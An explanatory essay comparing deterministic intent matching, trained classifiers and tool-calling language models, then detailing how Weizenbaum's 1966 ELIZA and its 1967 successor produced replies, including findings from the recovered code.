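# ELIZA, rule-based chatbots and the case for deterministic intent matching instead of language models

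## What separates a rule-based chatbot, an intent parser and a language model?

A *rule-based chatbot* matches what someone types or says against hand-written patterns and returns hand-written replies. The best-known early example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 1966 and which became famous for imitating a psychotherapist. ELIZA kept its keywords, patterns and replies in a *script*, a file separate from the program, so the same program could hold a different conversation with a new script. Later developers used written rules for practical jobs such as booking flights and switching on lights, where the program has to act as well as reply. Most have since moved to models that learn from examples. The most capable of these are *language models*, neural networks that learn to predict text and can write new replies or choose actions.

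A smart-home command makes a good test case because the right outcome is clear. Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. That text is the *utterance*, one thing a user says or types. The *intent* is the action the speaker wants, here turning something off, and it comes from a list that the developers fixed in advance. A *slot* is a detail the action needs, here which lights to turn off.

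### A written template

Home Assistant is free, open-source software that people run at home to control lights, locks and heating. Its matcher compares each utterance with *templates*, which are written sentence patterns. One template in Home Assistant's *Recognizing intents from user input* is `(turn | switch) on [the] {area} lights`. Round brackets hold alternatives, square brackets hold words that the speaker may leave out, and curly brackets mark a slot, here for the name of a room. In a home with five rooms, this template matches 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 sentences.

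The matcher checks the utterance word by word. "Turn" is one of the two verbs the template accepts. "Off" and "lights" must appear exactly, and "the" is optional. "Kitchen" must be on the household's list of areas. A match produces a small record with the intent (turn off), the area (kitchen) and the domain (light), which is Home Assistant's word for a kind of device. The domain has no curly brackets in the template. Home Assistant's *Template sentence syntax* explains that the template's author declares which kind of device the wording implies. Home Assistant then switches the lights off and speaks a reply from another file. Contributors test these replies against an expected text, such as "Turned on the light", and Home Assistant's *Test syntax* requires an exact match.

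Before the speaker said anything, contributors had chosen the verbs, the word order and the reply, and the household had supplied the name "kitchen". A *deterministic intent parser* is a program like this one, which uses written rules and no random choice to map an utterance to an intent and its slots.

If the speaker says "kill the kitchen lights", an ordinary request, nothing matches because the template doesn't include the verb "kill". *Coverage* is the share of real utterances that some rule matches. If a household makes 200 requests in a week and 170 match, coverage is 85 per cent. Home Assistant's contributors use "100% coverage" differently, to mean that a language has templates for every combination of slots they consider necessary.

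A system's *fallback* is what it does when no rule matches. It may ask again, or pass the utterance to a person or a language model. Home Assistant's simplest fallback is to reply "Sorry, I couldn't understand that". The matcher finds no match for "kill the kitchen lights", which asks for a listed action in unlisted words, or for a question about how long to boil an egg, so both get this reply. The egg question is an *out-of-scope request*, one that asks for something outside the system's list of intents.

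A *misfire*, in which a rule matches but triggers the wrong action, is usually worse than a failure to match. Home Assistant lets contributors list words for the matcher to skip, and its sample list contains "please" and "can you". Under that list, a visitor who asks "can you turn off the kitchen lights?" just to find out whether the system can do it will turn the lights off.

### A trained classifier

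An *intent classifier* is trained on examples instead of using written patterns. People label each example utterance with an intent, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the program mostly reproduces the labels. For a new utterance, the program uses the weights to score every intent on its list, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and returns the intent with the largest share.

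For example, the scores for "turn off the kitchen lights" might be 4 for turning off, 2 for turning on and 1 for changing the brightness. The usual conversion to probabilities raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so turning off gets e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹), or about 84 per cent. Turning on gets 11 per cent and changing the brightness gets 4 per cent. A further step, often another trained model, has to pick out "kitchen" as the area.

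In a trained intent parser, people choose the list of intents and label the examples, and training sets the weights the classifier uses to calculate the intent of a new sentence. The parser may classify "Kill the kitchen lights" as a request to turn them off even if that sentence was never among the examples, because modern classifiers represent phrases with similar uses by similar numbers.

The question about the egg is harder for a classifier. The shares it assigns to the listed intents must add up to one, so one of them always ranks first, even when none fits. Developers can reject any answer whose share falls below a threshold, or add a label for out-of-scope requests and train on examples of them. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test with 150 intents and a set of requests that fit none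 of them. The classifiers they tried sorted the in-scope requests well but struggled to spot the others. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the exercise with newer systems. Their best trained classifier caught only 58.1 per cent of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests in the test, even though it had been trained on examples of such requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic that worked only from the list of labels, caught 85.6 per cent.

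An intent classifier also cannot output a label that was absent from its training. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained a classifier on one app's intents. It labelled 96.8 per cent of that app's utterances correctly and none of the other's.

### A language model with tools

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To let it act, developers send it the utterance with a list of *tools*, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the request and the tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs it and sends back the result, and the model writes a reply.

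Home Assistant offers language models the same home-control intents its own matcher uses. It limits the models to devices the household has chosen to expose and checks the arguments of every call against the schema. For "turn off the kitchen lights", a language model normally returns a call to the turn-off tool with the area "kitchen" and the domain "light", the same record the template produced. Home Assistant's own code then operates the switch.

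The developers wrote the tools and their descriptions, and the household chose the devices. Within those limits, the model's weights and all the text in the request determined the outcome. By default, the model may call one tool, several or none. It also wrote the reply, which may be worded differently another time. This freedom lets a language model handle "kill the kitchen lights" or "it's too bright in here", although nobody wrote a template or labelled an example for either. It can also ask the user a question. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "It's dark" and gets a question in return, after which the device listens for the answer.

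Language models also mishandle requests. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested a working home-automation system in which one model call sorts each request under one of four labels and a later call picks the device. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in every role, the system handled 25 of 26 direct commands correctly. But it labelled "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" as conversation and did nothing. Asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door there opened, it switched on every light in the house, which had no door sensor. Versions with smaller models for the sorting and switching got both requests right.

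Developers can also build a *hybrid system*, which uses written rules for some steps and a language model for others. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* describes a setting, "prefer handling commands locally", that lets the built-in intents answer whatever they can and sends the rest to the language model. With this setting on, the kitchen lights go off without a call to the model, which still receives the question about the egg.

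### Four properties that people run together

Arguments about these systems tend to treat four properties as one: handwritten rules, determinism, fixed replies and correctness. For example, JarbasAl, a contributor to the open-source voice assistant OpenVoiceOS, writes in *Good Old-Fashioned AI* that the project accepts the work of designing rules manually in exchange for "guaranteed correctness".

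*Hand-written* means that people wrote the rules linking words to actions. A hand-written chatbot's output can still vary, for example when its script picks one of three greetings at random.

A program is *deterministic* if the same input in the same state always gives the same output. For example, Home Assistant can take the area from the device that picked up the voice, so "Turn off the lights in here" darkens the bedroom when said to the bedroom device and the kitchen when said to the kitchen device. The program is still deterministic, because the device is part of the state. A trained classifier is usually deterministic too, since its weights stop changing when training ends and it normally returns the top-scoring label. In a test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a graphics processor repeated one large matrix multiplication, the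 basic operation in such models, 1,000 times with identical results.

Language models usually give varying answers to the same prompt, partly by design. The program running the model normally draws each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. Output can vary even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token and should produce the same text each time. Thinking Machines Lab put the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

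The cause was the server, which processes many users' requests in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, the order affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new arithmetic was slower, and in a separate trial with a smaller model it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix for SGLang, a program that many organisations use to run language models.

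So a language model can be deterministic, though in 2025 nearly all hosted services were not. It is less clear how much this matters for a light switch. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent for Meta's llama3.1-8b, both now old models. The figure of 80 texts probably overstates the problem for home control, because a tool call that turns off a light is much shorter than a biography of Feynman and gives two runs fewer chances to differ.

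*Fixed replies* limit what a system can output. Many of Home Assistant's replies are set sentences with gaps for details such as a lamp's name and its new brightness. ELIZA's replies also came from a script, but they could repeat parts of the user's own sentence, so nobody could have listed them all beforehand. An application that uses a language model can run the model's tool call and print a stock sentence, so that the user never reads text the model wrote.

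Developers can confine the model's actions just as tightly. They can force a call to one particular tool, or give a slot a closed list of values such as "kitchen", "hall" and "bedroom". OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that after every token, the serving program works out which tokens the schema permits next and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model then cannot return "garage" as the area, although it may still refuse the request or reach its token limit before it finishes. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the values inside a valid structure could be wrong.

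*Correct* means that the outcome is what the speaker wanted, and none of the other properties guarantees it. Kasnesis and colleagues gave nine language models requests for devices that the building did not have, where the right response was to do nothing. The models produced 70 calls to operate something, and 53 of those calls named a device that was in the building. A closed list of valid devices would not have blocked any of these 53.

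A written rule can misread a request in the same way every time. Home Assistant's documentation contains the template `play {album} by {artist}`, in which both slots accept any text. Doris Day made an album called *Day by Day*. If a matcher splits the request "play day by day by doris day" at the first "by", it looks for an album called "day" by an artist called "day by doris day". The smallest model in the test by Kasnesis and colleagues was even more consistent, returning the same empty list of actions for all 116 device requests. It scored 33.6 per cent because 39 of the requests called for no action.

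### The claim about narrow tasks

A recurring claim in debates about chatbots is that a deterministic intent parser can replace a generative language model for a narrow task. Supporters argue that such a task has few actions and few ways to ask for them, so people can write the rules and get a program that is fast, cheap to run and predictable. JarbasAl makes this case for timers and volume controls, and HackerNoon's *Search as compilation for voice assistants* describes a switch to a parser after a language model treated "Only show urgent" as a new search. ELIZA often appears in such discussions as the parser's ancestor, and Science Friday's *Old fashioned Chatbots* (2023), a lesson for students, puts it first among the early chatbots in a passage on why rule-based programs are still useful.

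## How did the 1966 ELIZA produce its replies?

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966, for a large IBM computer that people used through typewriters. The user typed a message and pressed the carriage return twice, and the program typed its answer in capitals on the same machine. Users had to leave out question marks because the computer treated that key as a command to delete the line. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) explains the method in enough detail for a reader to carry it out by hand, and its appendix contains the whole of DOCTOR, the script that imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum did not publish the program itself, but a printout of an early version was found in the MIT archives in 2021, and it settles several points that the paper left vague.

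For each message, ELIZA chooses one keyword and compares the text with the patterns its script lists under that keyword. It then prints a reply for the first pattern that fits.

### Finding the keyword

ELIZA read a message from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of the script's keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 words, so most of what a user typed was missing from it. To avoid searching a whole list for each missing word, Weizenbaum used *hashing*, a fixed calculation that turns a word into a number. He stored the keywords in a table of 128 places, with at most two in each. "Always" came out as 14, so the program went straight to place 14 and compared the word only with the keywords stored there.

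The program also swaps pronouns as soon as it reads them, using the DOCTOR entries `YOU = I`, `I = YOU`, `ME = YOU` and `MY = YOUR`. "You", "I" and "my" are also keywords with their own patterns. "Me" has no patterns, so the program only swaps it.

When ELIZA reaches a comma or full stop, it drops everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't. In the conversation printed in Weizenbaum's paper, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" loses its first word, and "I need some help, that much seems certain" loses its second half. ELIZA therefore never works on more than one phrase of a message.

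The phrase that remains may hold several keywords. The script can give each a *rank*, and a keyword without one counts as 0. The program collects the keywords on a list called the *keystack*. A keyword that outranks all the earlier ones goes on top, and any other goes to the bottom. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". Without ranks, the program would choose "I", because it comes first, and reply with something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". DOCTOR gives "everybody" a rank of 2, so the program uses the patterns for "everybody" instead, and the first reply they produce is REALLY, EVERYBODY. Weizenbaum ranked such words highly because people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind.

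### Taking the sentence apart and putting it back together

A pattern that splits up text is a *decomposition rule*, and each reply that goes with it is a *reassembly rule*. Weizenbaum introduced both with the sentence "It seems that you hate me" and asked readers to imagine a foreigner who catches only "you" and "me". The decomposition rule `(0 YOU 0 ME)` also looks only for those two words. A 0 stands for any number of words, and any other number stands for exactly that many. The rule splits the sentence into four parts.

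| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Text | It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)` keeps only part 3 and produces WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The word "hate" does not affect the match, so "It seems that you paint me" would have produced WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I PAINT YOU. A stricter rule, `(0 YOU 1 ME)`, would also match the original sentence but not "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between "you" and "me".

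DOCTOR's version of the rule is different because the program swaps pronouns during the scan, before matching starts. After the scan, "It seems that you hate me" has become IT SEEMS THAT I HATE YOU, and the only keyword is "you". The keyword's first decomposition rule, `(0 I REMIND YOU OF 0)`, fails because the word "remind" is missing. The second, `(0 I ARE 0)`, fails because "hate" follows "I". The third, `(0 I 0 YOU)`, fits, again with "hate" as part 3. The script lists seven replies under this rule, to be used in order, and `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)` is the third. In a new conversation, ELIZA would therefore answer WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU, and would give the reply from Weizenbaum's explanation only when a third message fitted the rule.

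ELIZA uses the replies under a rule in order, storing a number beside the rule to mark the last one used, and goes through the whole list before repeating any. The DOCTOR script has four replies for a phrase in which "my" comes before a relative, and all four appear in the script's order in the printed conversation. When the user hopes to get along with "my mother", ELIZA answers TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. "My mother takes care of me" brings WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU, and "My father" brings YOUR FATHER. A later remark about the father brings WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER. The program would have followed the same order for a sister and a brother, since the script gives all these words the label FAMILY, though the replies can look like a growing interest in the user's home life.

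Script writers can save work by letting keywords share rules. The entry `(HOW (=WHAT))` makes the program treat "how" exactly as it treats "what". The PRE command rewrites the text before passing it to another keyword's rules, and Weizenbaum needed it for contractions. In "He says I'm depressed much of the time", the scan turns "I'm" into "you're". PRE then shortens the text to YOU ARE DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME and applies the rules for "I". One of these rules matches "you are" followed by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", and the reply is I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED.

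Another command, NEWKEY, abandons the current keyword and takes the next one from the keystack. Suppose a user types "My father can't remember me". "Remember" has rank 5 and "my" has rank 2, so the program tries "remember" first. The rules for "remember" look for "you remember" or "do I remember" in the swapped text, which contains neither. The last rule matches anything and contains only NEWKEY, so the program drops "remember", moves on to "my", finds the family word "father" and prints TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. NEWKEY lets a script writer make a rule depend on a phrase and still have a reply when the phrase is absent.

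### When no keyword turns up

Every script must contain an entry called NONE, with remarks that fit any message. DOCTOR has four, among them PLEASE GO ON and I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. ELIZA falls back on these when it finds no match, which the user can easily miss because a therapist might make the same remarks on purpose. The smart-home matcher in the previous section has to report that it found no match, or the user will wait for a light that never changes.

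ELIZA's other response to a message without keywords is to bring back something from earlier. DOCTOR's MEMORY entry names the keyword "my". Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a message, the program makes a second reply from the same text and queues it. In the printed conversation, the scan turns the third message, about the boyfriend, into YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. ELIZA prints this at once. It also fills in one of four memory templates, DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3, and stores the result.

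Twelve messages later the user types "Bullies". The word is not a keyword, and ELIZA prints the oldest reply in the queue, which asks whether "that" has something to do with the boyfriend. The reply is startling because ELIZA seems to have connected bullying with an event from the start of the session. Weizenbaum explained only that ELIZA prints a queued reply when "a certain counting mechanism" is in the right state, and that it chooses among the templates at random.

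Jeff Shrager's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021) traces the mechanism in the recovered code to a variable called LIMIT. LIMIT starts at 1, goes up by one with each message, and returns to 1 after 4, so it is 4 on the third, seventh, eleventh and fifteenth messages. ELIZA looks in the queue only if the message has no keyword and LIMIT is 4. "Bullies" is the fifteenth message. If it had come one message earlier or later, ELIZA would have replied I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY.

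Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, had already noticed that this reply uses the last of the script's four templates, whereas ELIZA normally starts with the first. In an email reproduced on ELIZAGEN, a website on the program's history, he took this as evidence that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to improve the conversation. Anthony Hay, a programmer who had rebuilt ELIZA from the 1966 description, answered that a random choice could well have landed on the last template. The code supports Weizenbaum's honesty but contradicts his account of how the program chose templates. Hay's *A Certain Counting Mechanism* explains that the program hashes the last word of the message to pick the template, so a message that ends in "here" always gets the same one.

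The recovered ELIZA is therefore deterministic in the sense used earlier. Its state consists of the counter, the position in each rotation and the queue of stored replies, and the same script and messages always produce the same conversation.

### What the recovered code showed

Shrager, who had written a widely copied imitation of ELIZA in the 1970s, found the printout with the MIT archivist Myles Crowley in a folder that MIT Libraries now catalogues as Weizenbaum's *Computer conversations, 1965*. The main program is about 230 lines long, and the code comes to about 2,600 lines with the library functions it depends on. Shrager and the historian David Berry found many of those functions on a later visit.

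The program treats the word "but" like a comma or a full stop and cuts the message there. Weizenbaum had not mentioned this, although the printed conversation depends on it. When the user types "You are not very aggressive but I think you don't want me to notice ...", ELIZA asks WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE. Without the cut, ELIZA would have added the rest of the message to its question, with the pronouns reversed.

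ELIZA has another set of stock remarks for messages that contain a keyword but fit none of that keyword's rules: PLEASE CONTINUE, HMMM, GO ON , PLEASE and I SEE. The value of LIMIT decides which one it prints. *ELIZA Reanimated!* includes a short session with the restored program in which the message "Anyone who has tried a LLM can see its potential" got PLEASE CONTINUE, probably because "can" is a keyword whose rules need "I" or "you" right after it.

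A third discovery, a complete teaching mode in the printout, explains the program's name. Weizenbaum named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, because a "teacher" could keep improving its language. The 1966 paper contains little more about teaching. The user enters the mode by typing a plus sign. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) tested it by adding rules for the word "hi". When they typed "hi to all my friends", the program replied YOUR FRIENDS because "my" outranked "hi". Their rule took effect after they raised the rank of "hi" to 9. Anyone who maintains a set of written rules meets the same difficulty, since a new rule may be correct and still be overridden by an old one.

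Weizenbaum's scripts grew through such small repairs. The printout holds two early versions of DOCTOR, which Hay (2024) compared with the published one. Between the two early versions, the number of replies under "what" went from three to nine, and "how" and "when" became keywords. In the earlier script, the reply DON'T YOU KNOW was misplaced outside the "perhaps" entry, as if it were a keyword entry itself. Hay suggests from these changes that Weizenbaum gradually improved the program's ability to hide its lack of understanding, almost without a plan.

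The printout dates from March 1965, and its code is older than the program in the paper, which Weizenbaum submitted that September. The older code has no keystack, so it remembers only the best keyword so far, and it lacks NEWKEY and PRE. Its keyword table has 32 places, compared with 128 in the paper. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five versions of ELIZA. They have not found source code for the more elaborate versions from 1967 on, which teachers at MIT and Harvard used.

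Lane and colleagues ran the code on a program that imitates the IBM 7094, using a restored copy of the operating system that MIT had run on that machine. Hay and a colleague typed in most of the printout by hand because software for reading scanned text did not work well enough on it. Three functions were missing. The team replaced one with a routine from the operating system and wrote the other two, working out what they should do from documentation of related software and from the code that called them. The functions that split up sentences and assemble replies use one of these two, so a small part of the core is inferred. ELIZA then started, accepted "Men are all alike" and crashed. After a long search, the team found a single wrong character in the code that reads input. On 21 December 2024 the program answered IN WHAT WAY, as it does in the paper. About 96 per cent of the running code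 came from the archive.

The team had no record of a conversation with either of the early scripts, so they loaded the published DOCTOR, with its printing errors corrected, and typed in the user's side of the 1966 conversation. The replies matched the paper except in two places, both because the old code lacked later features. "He says I'm depressed much of the time" needs PRE and produced gibberish without it, so the team typed "I am" instead of "I'm". "You are like my father in some ways" should produce WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE, but the old code cannot follow a link from one keyword's replies to another's, and it printed = DIT. Hay's own reconstruction, which includes the later features, reproduces the whole conversation.

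These runs show that the method described in the paper produces the replies printed there. They are weaker evidence of how ELIZA usually performed, because Weizenbaum chose the messages. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly composed the conversation for publication or heavily tidied a real one. The restored program also crashes on messages such as "you are 999 today" because it mistakes the number for a memory address, a fault that readers could not have guessed from the paper.

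### Why a therapist

DOCTOR imitates a therapist in the tradition of the psychologist Carl Rogers, drawing patients out largely by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because most conversations require both people to know something about the world, and a program of 1966 had nowhere to get that knowledge. A psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one speaker can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

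This setting meant that Weizenbaum did not have to give the program facts about boats or anything else. Users read background knowledge and insight into the replies, and some were hard to convince that no person was typing them. He intended ELIZA as a way to study how people and machines converse, and Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum never set out to build a chatbot.

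A home controller also needs little knowledge, because it handles only a few devices and a few actions. DOCTOR can accept a message on any subject, whether boats, mothers or lattice theory, because its replies don't depend on knowing anything about the subject. ELIZA is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that written rules suit narrow tasks, since its success came from playing a role in which no answer could be wrong.

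Weizenbaum thought the script contained some knowledge. For example, the rule that answers "Everybody hates me" by asking whether the user can think of anyone in particular is based on a guess about what people mean by "everybody". He saw a script as a loose model of some part of the world, and thought that writing one showed its author exactly where their understanding of the subject fell short.

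### What the program lacked

ELIZA does not represent what a sentence means. It handles words as strings of letters and, apart from a few labels such as FAMILY, has no information about them. When one of the restorers typed "I need to write a blog post about restoring you to working order", the program found "you" and "I" in the swapped text and treated all the words between them as something the two parties do to each other. The reply began PERHAPS IN YOUR FANTASY WE NEED TO WRITE A BLOG POST and ended RESTORING EACH OTHER. A 0 in an ELIZA rule accepts anything, whereas Home Assistant's slot for a room accepts only names on the household's list.

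ELIZA keeps almost no context. It discards each message after answering it, except for a few that it turns into finished replies and stores in a memory queue for later use. If a user says he is not married and later mentions his wife, ELIZA cannot detect the apparent contradiction. Weizenbaum hoped a later program would build up a picture of the user and infer that such a man might be widowed or divorced. ELIZA cannot draw valid conclusions from what it is told, which Weizenbaum considered the crucial test of understanding.

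The script can only print text. No rule sets a timer or looks up a fact, so a misfire produces just one odd sentence, which the rotation of replies soon covers up. Weizenbaum saw that this limit came from the script's purpose and not from pattern matching itself. He described ELIZA as a translator from English into English, and suggested that the output could equally be machine code for solving a problem. His example was STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in words.

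Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main aims so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. A program that people could use for real communication would instead have to reveal its misunderstandings, so that the user could supply what was missing.

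## What changed when ELIZA was given a narrow task?

Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, published in August 1967, described a new program that had replaced the first ELIZA and kept its name. The old program could print plausible remarks and keep simple tallies, but it could not calculate in any general way. The new one had an *evaluator*, which could compute expressions of any complexity and store the results for later use. The new program could also hold three scripts in memory at once and fetch others from a disk.

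Weizenbaum wanted several scripts because the meaning of a message depends on the conversation around it. By 1967 DOCTOR already made small adjustments of this kind. When a user answers IS THAT THE REAL REASON with "Maybe", the program treats "maybe" as "no" and prints WHAT IS A BETTER REASON THEN. A few lines later, after suggesting a psychological cause for the user's headache, it treats "maybe" as "yes". The script writer does this by attaching extra rules to a decomposition rule, and these extra rules apply only while the topic is current.

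The new system could do the same with whole scripts. Weizenbaum imagined a hospital where a main script interviews patients first, using just enough medical knowledge to send each one to the right department. It then calls in a specialist's script, which can hand the patient back with an explanation. The word "tone" would probably mean muscle tone in a script for internal medicine and a sound in a script for ear problems. One huge script could cover both, but Weizenbaum thought it would be very hard to modify, whereas a specialist might find time to write a short one.

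### The area of a ball

Weizenbaum demonstrated the evaluator with a script for arithmetic. In the printed dialogue, the user types formulas in English for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, and adds that an object's diameter is twice its radius. The user then says that a ball's radius is 10 and asks for the ball's area.

Nobody has told the program what a ball is. It has three formulas for an area, and each needs a different measurement.

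| Shape | Area | Is the measurement available for the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | π × radius² | Yes, 10 |
| Sphere | π × diameter² | Only if a ball is also an "object", which makes the diameter 20 |
| Square | side² | No |

The program prints THE ASSUMPTION THAT BALL IS CIRCLE IS CONSISTENT and prompts the user to say whether to continue. "Consistent" seems to mean only that the program has the number the formula needs, since it proposes only the square when the user later gives a plate a side of 10 and no radius. The user types "no" to the circle, and the program proposes that a ball is a sphere and an object. When the user types "yes", it doubles 10, squares the result, multiplies by pi and prints 1256.6359, which is right to two decimal places.

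The program stores the confirmed assumption, so when the user asks for the ball's diameter, it prints 20 without asking another question. Later the user states that a globe is a sphere, that a sphere is an object, and that the globe has a radius of 10, and the program immediately gives its area. Unlike the first ELIZA, this version combines several stored facts to produce an answer nobody typed in.

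The user still has to judge whether an assumption is true. A user who typed "yes" to the first proposal would have received 314.159, the area of a circle, and the program would have stored the false assumption.

The user can also add vocabulary. After the user types "When I say board I mean plate", the program can work out that three times the side of the board is 30. The user names this number x, defines a function f(z) as z squared minus z, and gets 870 for f(x). The user then adds German equivalents for "what is" and "squared" and asks for "x quadrat", but types "wieviel is" instead of "wieviel ist". The program prints I DIDN'T UNDERSTAND YOU. When the user corrects the spelling, it prints 900.

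### Concealing a misunderstanding and revealing it

The arithmetic script has only about a dozen keys that lead to decomposition rules, among them "let", "define", "compute", "call", "what the" and "of the". Weizenbaum tested the idea of a limited context on the sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means". Five of the keys occur in it, but no rule fits the whole sentence, so the program would reply that it didn't understand.

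Weizenbaum thought DOCTOR could perhaps handle this sentence. The only word in it that has its own replies in the 1966 script is "what", and the first of those replies is WHY DO YOU ASK. A user might well interpret that as a therapist's question about the sea.

DOCTOR hid its misunderstandings to keep the conversation going. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the illusion worked, but he also thought the program's aim had to change. He wrote that people sometimes hide a misunderstanding out of politeness, but "we cannot afford to elevate this occasional tactic to a universal strategy".

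The arithmetic script reveals misunderstandings by reporting when no rule fits and by printing an assumption before acting on it. Both depend on the program detecting that something is missing. If a user typed "When I say stop I mean it", the sentence would fit the pattern for definitions, and the program would presumably record "it" as the meaning of "stop". In the terms used for smart-home commands, this would be a misfire, and the script reveals only gaps in its coverage. Weizenbaum's dialogue has no example of a rule that fits but gives the wrong result.

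### Understanding for a purpose

Weizenbaum defended the new program with an argument about what "understanding" means. People interpret words through their own beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience. No two lives are the same, so nobody understands another person completely, and no test could prove that they had. Yet people agree that they understand one another "to within acceptable tolerances". Those tolerances depend on the purpose of the conversation, so a machine should be judged by whether it understands well enough for a given purpose.

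A known purpose also limits what people are likely to say and what they are likely to mean. A script's keywords are guesses about what people will say, and its decomposition rules are guesses about what they will mean. Weizenbaum concluded that a program could recognise language for practical purposes within a fixed context, even a fairly broad one, but that a program that understood language in general was "for the present beyond our means".

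Weizenbaum relied on an everyday standard for evidence of understanding. We feel understood when the other person asks relevant questions and eventually answers ours or solves the problem. The arithmetic program did both, and he held that it had understood what it was told.

One objection is that "ball" is only a label to the program, which would calculate the area of a "sorrow" with a radius of 10 in the same way. Weizenbaum accepted that a machine might deal with some ideas only symbolically, and compared this to his own understanding, as a man, of "female jealousy". Whether his answer succeeds depends on whether understanding means being able to use what one is told or having some idea of the things themselves. Being able to use it is enough for someone who only wants the area of a ball.

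According to Weizenbaum, DOCTOR also needed a context. He told people to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in the role throughout. Even then, some of the replies were unspectacular, and they got worse remarkably quickly when people dropped the role. DOCTOR had no limit on subject matter, but it depended on the user's cooperation.

This is an early form of the case for narrow systems, which holds that a few written rules can be enough if the task is fixed. Weizenbaum showed that such rules can work for someone who knows how to phrase a request. He did not report giving the arithmetic script to strangers or counting how many of their sentences matched, so how often it would work for other people is unknown. He also had no general system to compare it with. He argued that a narrow context made language recognition possible, not that rules do a narrow job as well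 as a more general program would.

### Scripts for teaching, research and poetry

Weizenbaum left therapy to others and was more confident about teaching. He thought multiple-choice drills were best done without a computer. But he expected that a student who had just studied a narrow part of a subject would share a context with the program, and could discuss the material with it in ordinary sentences.

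His example was a script by Edwin Taylor of MIT's Education Research Center about how to set clocks in New York and San Francisco to the same time, a problem from relativity. The student may first ask questions, such as whether telegraph signals are allowed, and then types "ready" to begin a quiz. The student first proposes carrying a watch from one city to the other. The program asks whether the watch will travel much more slowly than light, accepts the method and asks for another.

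The student now proposes sending light in both directions from St Louis. The program asks whether that point is halfway between the cities, then prints its interpretation of the plan for the student to confirm. Next it prints AHA, I'VE GOT YOU and asks how the student, who is trying to give two distant clocks the same time, can assume that the two signals leave at the same time. The student answers that they leave from the same point, and the program prints RIGHT, explaining that "same time" is unambiguous for events that happen close together. A final question brings out the other assumption, that both signals travel at the same speed.

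The program can sustain this because it asks most of the questions. Many of them need only "yes" or a single noun in reply, so Taylor had few answers to foresee at each step. In the arithmetic dialogue, the user leads and must phrase each request in a way the script covers. The student's explanation about the signals leaving from one point is the hardest reply to match. The printed dialogue doesn't show which words the script needed or what it would have done with a bad reason.

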